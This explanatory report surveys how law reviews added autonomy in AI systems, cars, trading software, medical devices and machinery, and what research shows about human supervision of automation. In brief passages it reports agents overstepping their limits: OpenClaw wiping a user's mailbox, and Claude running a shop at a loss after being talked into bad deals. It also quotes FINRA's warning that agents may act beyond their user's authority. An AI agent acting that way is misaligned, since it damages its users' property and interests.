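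The broker must have automatic controls that check each order before it reaches the exchange. The controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. They must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

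A duty of this kind needs no review trigger. A regulator needs a trigger when it examines a product once and later has to decide whether a new version is still the product it examined. The market access rule applies to every order, whether the software is ten years old, was updated that morning or is a completely new kind of trading agent, so nobody has to choose a reference version. A company can't avoid such a duty by making its changes small, and a newcomer faces the same duty as an established firm.

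However, this approach works best where every action passes through one point at which someone can stop it, as orders do at a broker. An email provider could check outgoing messages in a similar way, whichever agent wrote them, but a car has no comparable checkpoint between its decision to turn and the turn. The controls also catch only the kinds of mistakes that someone has defined in advance. A program could still lose a lot of money through thousands of orders that each look normal and stay within the limit.

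The broker also has to carry out the duty properly. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's trading failure happened in 2012. European regulators combine the two methods by requiring controls on orders and tests of a trading algorithm before its first use and before any substantial update. The testing requirement brings back a review trigger, so firms must again decide what counts as substantial, but a firm that decides wrongly still has the controls on each order.

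### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the same test, substantial modification, to many kinds of product. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Intended purpose includes what the provider says in its instructions and advertising, so a company that markets an update as "fully autonomous" makes it harder to argue that the purpose is unchanged. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a substantially modified system counts as a new one.

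Because later changes are judged against the initial assessment, much depends on how broadly the provider writes it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, described this as a strategic choice. A provider that anticipates many kinds of change has more work at the start but can make those changes later without a new assessment. Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank that received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft. Even when a new assessment is needed, the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

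Schnurr also described a hazard that no single product's trigger would catch. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate. But the second system's maker tested it with the old scores, so its alarms may now come too late. Neither company has made a substantial modification, yet the combination has become more dangerous. This kind of failure is likely to become more common as companies connect more automatic systems to one another.

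The trigger is also a poor fit for general-purpose AI. If a company lets a chat assistant plan and use other software, the assistant may start doing things that the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The original assistant did not need a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare the new version with. A separate rule applies if someone changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Schnurr pointed out that this rule suits a company's deliberate decision better than a purpose that emerges from the agent's own actions. The same difficulty would arise with Copilot in Outlook if a manager began using it to rank candidates.

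### Annex I and the Digital Omnibus

An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as recruitment or education, or because it belongs to a product that already has European safety rules. Annex I of the AI Act lists those products in two sections. For products in Section A, including medical devices, lifts and toys, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, including cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, but EU lawmakers have to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for the sector. An AI system that steers a car therefore has to meet type-approval rules, while one that reads X-rays generally has to meet both medical-device law and the AI Act.

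For Section A products, a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product is of a kind that requires an outside assessment. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reported in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Commission interprets the assessment condition broadly in its draft, which would make more systems high-risk than many businesses had assumed.

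Lawmakers changed the scheme in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation also moved machinery from Section A to Section B and narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience. A system still counts if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, however modest the purpose its maker gives it.

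The new dates come with an exemption similar to grandfathering. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells its first AI-controlled lift in July 2028 could go on selling identical lifts for years without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launched in September 2028 would have to meet them all. This gives companies a reason to release a product before the deadline and then keep each improvement too small to count as significant, and Stavins's work on pollution rules suggests they will do so.

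Machinery makers had campaigned for their move to Section B to avoid two sets of rules for one machine. A company that adds AI to a forklift's emergency brake would have had to show that it met both the machinery regulation and the AI Act, each with its own requirements for documents and quality control. The standards meant to explain the Act's requirements were also late. Lawmakers accepted that the two regulations might overlap and that preparing for the Act was more burdensome than expected. For products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching duty under the AI Act.

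Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argued against the move on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagined a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The AI Act's binding rules on data, record-keeping and quality management would help in such a case, and Ståhl and Romani argued that the machinery regulation has no equivalent. They also thought the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. The Omnibus supports this point, since its preamble describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it and lists provisions that let companies combine the two assessments.

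Their warning of a legal limbo until 2028 is less convincing. The high-risk duties for other products don't start until August 2028 either, so replacing those duties for machinery causes no further delay if the new rules arrive on time. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must by that date add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, with a consistent level of protection. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behavior. The main risk is that the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements, which nobody can judge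 until it publishes them.

Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for industry. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers had only postponed the problem. The delay helps companies, but most of the requirements will still take effect in 2027 and 2028.

The machinery regulation separately requires a review when a machine is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary. The definition expressly includes digital changes, so a software update that lets a machine move by itself could qualify.

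### The triggers compared

| Product and law | What triggers a new review | Reference version | Who decides first | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | A design change; current standards apply in full if it is significant | Certified design, counting all earlier relevant changes | FAA | The change and affected areas meet the standards |
| Medical device, US 510(k) | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Most recently cleared version | Manufacturer | Substantial equivalence to a predicate, unless an approved plan covers the change |
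| Car, US | Nothing | None | Manufacturer | Nothing before an update; it must fix safety defects afterwards |
| Car, Europe | A modification that affects the approved type | Approved type | Manufacturer, then the authority | Continued compliance, including with UN Regulation 171 |
| Trading software, US | Nothing; the duty applies to every order | None | Broker | Working controls on orders |
| High-risk AI system, EU (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A substantial modification | Initial conformity assessment | Provider | Compliance in a new assessment |
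| Machinery, EU (from January 2027) | An unplanned change that adds risk and requires new protection | Machine as its manufacturer planned and assessed it | Whoever makes the change | Compliance in a new assessment |

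## What the law requires of standalone agents and driverless vehicles

A new kind of product may face a special approval process, an old rule written for something else, or hardly any rule at all. In the summer of 2026, two American companies were preparing to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, had asked NHTSA to exempt its car from the standards it couldn't meet, and NHTSA took about ten months to answer. Tesla certified that its Cybercab met the standards and began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, without an exemption. A company launching an email agent at the same time needed no approval and had no product standards to meet.

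### Permits to drive without a driver

American states license human drivers, so most of the law on driverless vehicles is also state law. California has one of the most detailed systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The DMV announced a thorough revision of its rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), a manufacturer must now take the three steps in order and log at least 100,000 miles for cars, or a million for heavy trucks, before offering driverless commercial service.

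A hundred thousand miles is enough to reveal whether a car keeps stopping in the middle of the road, but it is weak evidence about how often the car crashes. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. A driverless car that crashed twice as often would have about a two-in-three chance of completing its 100,000 miles without a crash. But the mileage is only a minimum, and the manufacturer also has to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe.

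Unlike federal car law, California's permit rules require a new review when a manufacturer makes certain changes. It needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from a different automation level to different days of operation, and this can add mileage and safety-case requirements. The manufacturer must also show that it could pay a $5 million judgment. Since July 2026, police have been able to send it a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also suspend a permit after the cars are released, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

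None of this applies to Level 2 systems, because a human is still legally driving. In 2025 Tesla began offering rides around San Francisco in cars that steered themselves under an employee's supervision, and it needed only an ordinary permit for chauffeured cars. The permit system depends on who is responsible for the driving, even if the software drives the same way on the same streets. It also applies only in California. Texas required no permit until 2026, and the authorization it now issues is based largely on the company's own statements about its vehicles.

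A more uniform system may come from the United Nations. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle-regulation forum approved a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, and Covington (2026) reported that the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK all supported it. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to settle how they apply to driverless vehicles. It had drafted two versions of the new requirements, one for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type and one for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The drafts required a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing safety, present a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after sale. UN regulations usually take effect at least six months after a vote, so the type-approval version was not expected to apply before early 2027. The American vote has no legal effect in the United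 States until NHTSA writes its own rule.

### Exemptions for cars without controls

Even with a state permit, a car without manual controls may need an exemption from federal safety standards. NHTSA must generally find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the car would be at least as safe as one that meets the standards. In 2020, Nuro received the first commercial exemption for an automated vehicle, a small delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Nuro could leave out the mirrors and the standard windshield because nobody would be inside to use them.

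Zoox carries people, and it began much as Tesla later did, by certifying its own vehicles as compliant with federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023. The agency had exempted 347 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024 under a program for research and demonstrations, but American-built vehicles didn't qualify until it expanded the program in April 2025. That August, Zoox received the first exemption for American-built vehicles. As a condition, according to NHTSA, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met federal standards, and the agency closed its investigation. The exemption let Zoox carry passengers legally but not charge them.

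Zoox applied for a commercial exemption the next month. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026 and received more than a hundred. Supporters included disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, while organized labor was critical. NHTSA (2026) granted a two-year exemption starting 31 July 2026. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, lamps, brakes and crash protection. Smart Cities Dive noted that Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could take fares there.

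Those eight standards have little to do with whether the software drives well. NHTSA addressed that through a condition of the exemption, under which it issues Zoox Operational Authorizations that it can expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson, another law firm, described this as a way to widen a vehicle's operations gradually. To omit equipment such as windshield wipers, Zoox therefore had to accept continuing federal supervision of its driving software, which a driverless taxi with a steering wheel can avoid. The less conventional vehicle does better on the review test, although its missing wipers are probably not the main hazard.

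This advantage may be temporary. NHTSA has proposed changing several standards so that they no longer require equipment for a human driver, and it acknowledged in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. Its June 2026 proposal on brakes would drop the requirement for a hand or foot control in vehicles that no human will drive, but they would still have to stop within the same distance. The brake standard doesn't test whether the software brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA called a separate question about the driving system.

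The agency has begun work on performance standards for that separate question, through a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International. It withdrew an earlier plan for a voluntary oversight program, which neither industry nor safety groups had liked, on the same day it proposed the brake changes. If the equipment rules change before the performance standards are ready, a company will be able to remove the steering wheel without any federal review of the software that replaces it.

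### A prescribing program on probation

Utah has applied a similar idea to medicine in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. The pilot lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the system's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

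In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the physician can only find and correct it afterward. By the third, an individual mistake may go unnoticed unless the patient complains. The numbers are reasonable for a low-risk treatment. If physicians found no serious errors in 500 cases, the true rate would probably be below about 0.6 percent, which would be reassuring for an acne cream but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

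A patient count alone is also not enough to decide when physicians should review the system. If the company replaces the underlying model after the 500th patient, the evidence from the first 500 will concern a system no longer in use, so the physician checks ought to start again. Utah's permission covers only state rules on who may prescribe and can't waive federal law on medical devices.

### The Cybercab and the foot control

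Tesla began commercial Cybercab service on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) put the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and noted that they have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla had certified them as meeting "all applicable" federal standards. The audit is partly about which standards are applicable, since Tesla may have decided that some don't apply to a car without a human driver.

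A week later the agency sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reported that failing to answer fully and truthfully could bring penalties of up to $139 million. One request concerns the brake standard, which says that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control." Others concern mirrors and turn signals, which must cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them afterwards could break the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

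Tesla will probably argue that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that does all the driving. The argument has some merit, because a brake pedal exists so that a driver can stop the car, and in a driverless taxi it would mostly give passengers a way to interfere. NHTSA evidently considers the requirement outdated for such cars, since it has proposed dropping it.

The proposal is also the best argument against Tesla, because an agency wouldn't need to remove a requirement that didn't apply. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA agreed to treat a self-driving system as the "driver" under some standards, but said the foot-control requirement would need a rule change or an exemption. The agency used a formal rule to adapt its crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels. When it opened the audit, NHTSA said existing standards remain in force until it finishes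 revising them. Based on the published text, the agency seems to have the stronger case, at least on brakes.

Outsiders can't examine Tesla's full reasoning for certifying that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The company asked NHTSA for eight more weeks to reply to its questions, received about four, and answered by the new deadline, 30 October. Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the answer was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. NHTSA can read the answers, so it can still review the certification. But an audit doesn't take cars off the road, and the agency began asking questions only after the cars were carrying passengers.

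The Zoox case suggests that this could end with Tesla applying for an exemption. Under a rule NHTSA announced with the Zoox decision, exemptions can now cover vehicles already built. Exempting Tesla would be a sensible way to deal with harmless violations of outdated rules, but other companies would learn that they can launch first and apply later if they can bear the legal risk. The exemption would also cap production at 2,500 vehicles a year. That would seriously restrict Tesla, whose head, Elon Musk, reportedly plans a national rollout (Fortune, 2026).

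### Old duties for automated advisers

Financial law has been easier to extend. An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, asks a customer some questions and then uses software to choose and manage a portfolio. In the United States, such a firm registers with the SEC under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as a human advisory firm would. It owes clients the same fiduciary duty to act in their best interest and disclose conflicts. SEC staff said in 2017 that, to meet this duty, a robo-adviser should tell clients how its algorithm works and where it may fail, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor its code.

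The SEC's registration of a robo-adviser isn't an approval, and the agency doesn't examine the algorithm before the firm takes on customers. It has still penalized some failures. Wealthfront, one of the largest robo-advisers, told clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, a kind of repurchase that can cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss. It did not, and wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in its tax strategy. The SEC fined the firm $250,000 in 2018. It didn't have to decide whether the software was defective, because Wealthfront had made a false statement about it.

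The Advisers Act fits new technology better than the brake standard does because it regulates what an adviser owes the client and leaves open how the adviser does the work. The duty to act in a client's interest still makes sense when a program chooses the shares. The brake standard requires a foot control, which makes little sense in a vehicle with no human driver. But a general duty gives a firm less guidance on how to comply. An adviser can't run a test to prove its loyalty, and regulators may discover what the duty requires of an algorithm only after clients have lost money.

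Brokers now face this uncertainty with AI agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, published its 2026 annual oversight report in December 2025. In it, FINRA warned that an agent might act without human approval or beyond the authority its user intended, and that a long chain of steps can be hard to reconstruct. It suggested that firms consider monitoring which systems an agent can access, recording its actions, restricting what it may do and deciding where a person should step in. These suggestions created no new legal duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply, so a broker can't blame the agent for a bad trade. A member of the public who connects a general-purpose agent to a brokerage account is in a weaker position, because the agent's maker may not be a broker or an adviser.

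### How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. An agent that reads and sends email clearly fits this definition, though the Act has no separate legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the omission as a deliberate choice that spares lawmakers from revising the definition whenever the technology changes.

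The Act places few duties on AI systems in general. It bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The demanding requirements on testing, records and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain AI systems in regulated products and systems that the provider intends for one of eight listed areas, such as recruitment or the administration of justice. A general assistant for email and files falls outside both groups. Even within a listed area, a provider can claim an exception for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

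The result depends heavily on the job, as several examples from *AI Agents Under EU Law* illustrate.

| What the agent does | Main consequence under EU law |
|---|---|
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it feeds credit or insurance decisions |
| Screens and ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Checks invoices and triggers payments | Data-protection duties; high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
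| Writes and deploys code | Transparency duties; cybersecurity law if the code goes into digital products |

Two agents could therefore run on the same model, with the same access to a company's files, and only one would need a conformity assessment. This distinction makes sense for software with a fixed job, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may check an invoice in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon.

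The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, whatever the agent's job is. If an agent is built on another company's model, only that company has these duties. All model providers must document their models, with some relief for open-source ones. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training, must also evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Staes-Polet (2025) argued in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that model providers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

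Many companies meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which receives relatively little attention in the Act itself. But the code focuses on very large harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model provider could carefully assess all of these risks without considering how often an agent will email a confidential file to the wrong person.

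### Does existing law already cover agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argued that the Act's deeper problem, beyond classification, is that it treats an AI system as a fixed artifact. It assumes that a provider can define the system's boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clear role. All three assumptions fit agents poorly, because an agent chooses its own steps, works through other companies' software and behaves differently in different settings.

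Their example is a vending machine. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved greatly since, so the losses are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. The difference between the two offices is still relevant, because an assessment of the system at Anthropic would have missed the problem. Much of it came from people at the Journal who were trying to talk the agent into bad deals.

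Gardhouse and colleagues also concluded that when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, requiring each to pass information to the next may still leave nobody responsible for the whole system. They added that regulators who check only occasionally lack the tools to monitor an agent or intervene in what it is doing. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which could delay a response while they decide which of them should handle the case.

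*AI Agents Under EU Law* offers a more optimistic reading. It argues that the laws that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. A provider should therefore begin by listing all the agent's actions, data flows and connections, and work out which laws each one triggers. An agent that handles personal data comes under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and one that posts on a platform may come under the Digital Services Act. These laws apply whether or not the AI Act classes the agent as high-risk.

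British regulators have taken a similar position. In March 2026 the UK's competition authority said that consumer law applies to a company's conduct whether a person or an agent carries it out. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Reed Smith (2026), four UK regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, agreed that existing frameworks cover most agents. The European Commission's help desk also said that the AI Act classifies agents much like other AI systems, though it called its thinking "preliminary."

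The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Existing law clearly covers many things that agents do, but most of those laws apply to particular acts, such as misusing data or misleading a customer, and don't require an outsider to check the agent before release. Even *AI Agents Under EU Law* concluded that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways its provider can't trace. The Act in effect prohibits such an agent, but the prohibition will only work if somebody detects the drift.

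General-purpose agents arguably belong in the high-risk category too. Since advertising counts toward a system's intended purpose, a company that sells an agent for "any office task" and doesn't exclude recruitment has arguably told customers that they can use it to screen applicants. On this reading, an agent sold for every use is also sold for the high-risk ones, and its provider takes on the duties that go with them. Ordinary office work can easily fall within the Act's high-risk areas. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) links some of its test tasks for office agents to those areas, although the agents only read and edit files.

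The argument is attractive because it would stop companies from avoiding duties by being vague. But a provider can still avoid them by excluding specific uses. One sentence in the terms of use forbidding recruitment might be enough, even if the agent would still rank résumés on request. Regulators could answer that an exclusion counts only if the provider enforces it, for example by making the agent refuse. Staes-Polet called the high-risk status of agents an open question in 2025, and companies have little reason to settle it before the postponed duties begin in December 2027.

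### Voluntary commitments and liability

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will be choosing auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Outside audits could still improve on an assessment that only the company sees. But the commitments concern how a company governs itself, and they don't require it to submit a new agent for review.

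The more immediate change in the EU is a revised Product Liability Directive, which governs redress for harm caused by products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Agents already on sale by that date remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product and treats built-in and standalone agents alike.

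Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. It can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person, so a clause making the user responsible for everything an agent does would not defeat such a claim.

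The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If a commercial agent wiped someone's personal mailbox, as OpenClaw began to do with Summer Yue's, the cost of recovering the messages could count, but not the cost of recovering messages used for work. The directive excludes free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. It also excludes purely financial loss and loss of privacy, which are among the most likely harms from an office agent. Someone whose medical records an agent emailed to a stranger might instead have a GDPR claim against the organization that used the agent. A company whose sales plans leaked the same way would have to rely on its contracts or on national liability law.

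## How well people supervise partial automation

When a company adds autonomy to a familiar product, it usually keeps a person as the safeguard. The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road, airline pilots monitor the autopilot, and an Outlook user approves the message before Copilot sends it. American law lets a carmaker sell automatic steering without showing that drivers can supervise it, so researchers have mostly studied this question after the cars were on the road.

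### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of what can go wrong when people supervise automation. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers tend to think of human operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly if they no longer run the process themselves.

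Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching, the expert may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have time to do.

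Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance (sustained attention to rare events) which found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't keep them attentive, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task," because they have no good way of checking those decisions as they happen.

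She suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure can become serious within seconds, the response must also be automatic. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. That last rule poses a problem for driver assistance, because a car can't simply switch off on a highway and its driver may have only seconds to react.

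Bainbridge supported her argument with examples and other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, but the argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology and concluded that the ironies remained, even though the machines had become faster and more reliable.

### More automation, worse recovery

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A program with a low degree of automation might only draw attention to a problem, while one with a high degree might choose a response and carry it out. The findings are rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another.

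| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these were statistically significant except workload, which narrowly missed significance. The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the automation went from supplying information to choosing the action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in that group, but apparently only two of the experiments measured it. A sharper trade-off is still plausible, because people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of what is going on. A car makes the same change when it goes from warning about lane drift to steering, as does an email program when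 it goes from flagging messages to answering them.

The correlations measure only how regularly people got worse, not by how much. Most of the participants were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the selection of experiments was reasonable, but they doubted that anyone can predict performance in a complex workplace from studies like these. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance. Studies of trained professionals in realistic equipment are therefore worth more than their small samples suggest.

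### Pilots with the automation switched off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off. The 16 pilots were a little rusty, but most could still scan the instruments and fly the airplane by hand.

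The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without the computer that normally manages the route, only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. None of them ever practiced this older way of navigating.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots. When an altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But five didn't check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

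Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered about 20 percent of the time when the route computer was on and 5 percent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. The study had only 16 pilots, and the link could mean that wandering attention had eroded their skills or that weaker pilots were also less attentive. The researchers hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so they couldn't measure decline directly.

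The simulator also left out a safeguard, because the second pilot carried out instructions but had agreed not to point out mistakes. In real airliners, the second pilot's cross-checking catches many errors. Manufacturers have proposed doing without it during the cruise portion of long flights, when one pilot would stay at the controls while the other rested, so that airlines could carry fewer relief pilots.

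The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots on duty. The pilot flying might fall asleep or become incapacitated with nobody there to notice, and even a visit to the toilet would leave the controls unattended. Nobody would cross-check for errors. The resting pilot could come back in an emergency, but people are slow and confused just after waking, and the pilot would also lack the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to acquire.

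The study found that the case for one pilot in cruise being as safe as two was too weak. It didn't prove that the change would cause more accidents, but in aviation a weak safety case is enough to stop a change. By the review test, this is about the best oversight of added autonomy available, because the regulator examined the human safeguard before anyone weakened it.

### Forty minutes in a simulated car

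Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, then at Texas Tech University, tested whether Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), volunteers spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself while they watched for hazards it would miss. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. According to ScienceBlog's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, the 22 young adults in the study detected 30 percent fewer hazards by the end than at the start.

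Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) described how the team then repeated the exercise with 60 drivers and found that detection fell by 7 to 21 percent. Most of the loss came after the first ten minutes. The drivers did worse when more vehicles appeared and when they couldn't predict which side of the road to watch. This suggests that the task wore them out, although many people assume that supervisors get bored. If the drivers were exhausted, giving them something extra to do would make things worse, though it might help if they were bored.

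The task was unlike ordinary driving. A parked car appeared in the fog every two or four seconds and vanished after a third of a second, and the driver had to press a button if it stuck out about 15 inches into the lane. Cabrall et al. (2016) had already found little overlap between the classic laboratory tests of vigilance and the tasks that driving researchers use, and major differences between simulator studies and studies on real roads. So although the 30 percent figure is good evidence that attention declines, it does not reliably show how many real hazards a driver would miss.

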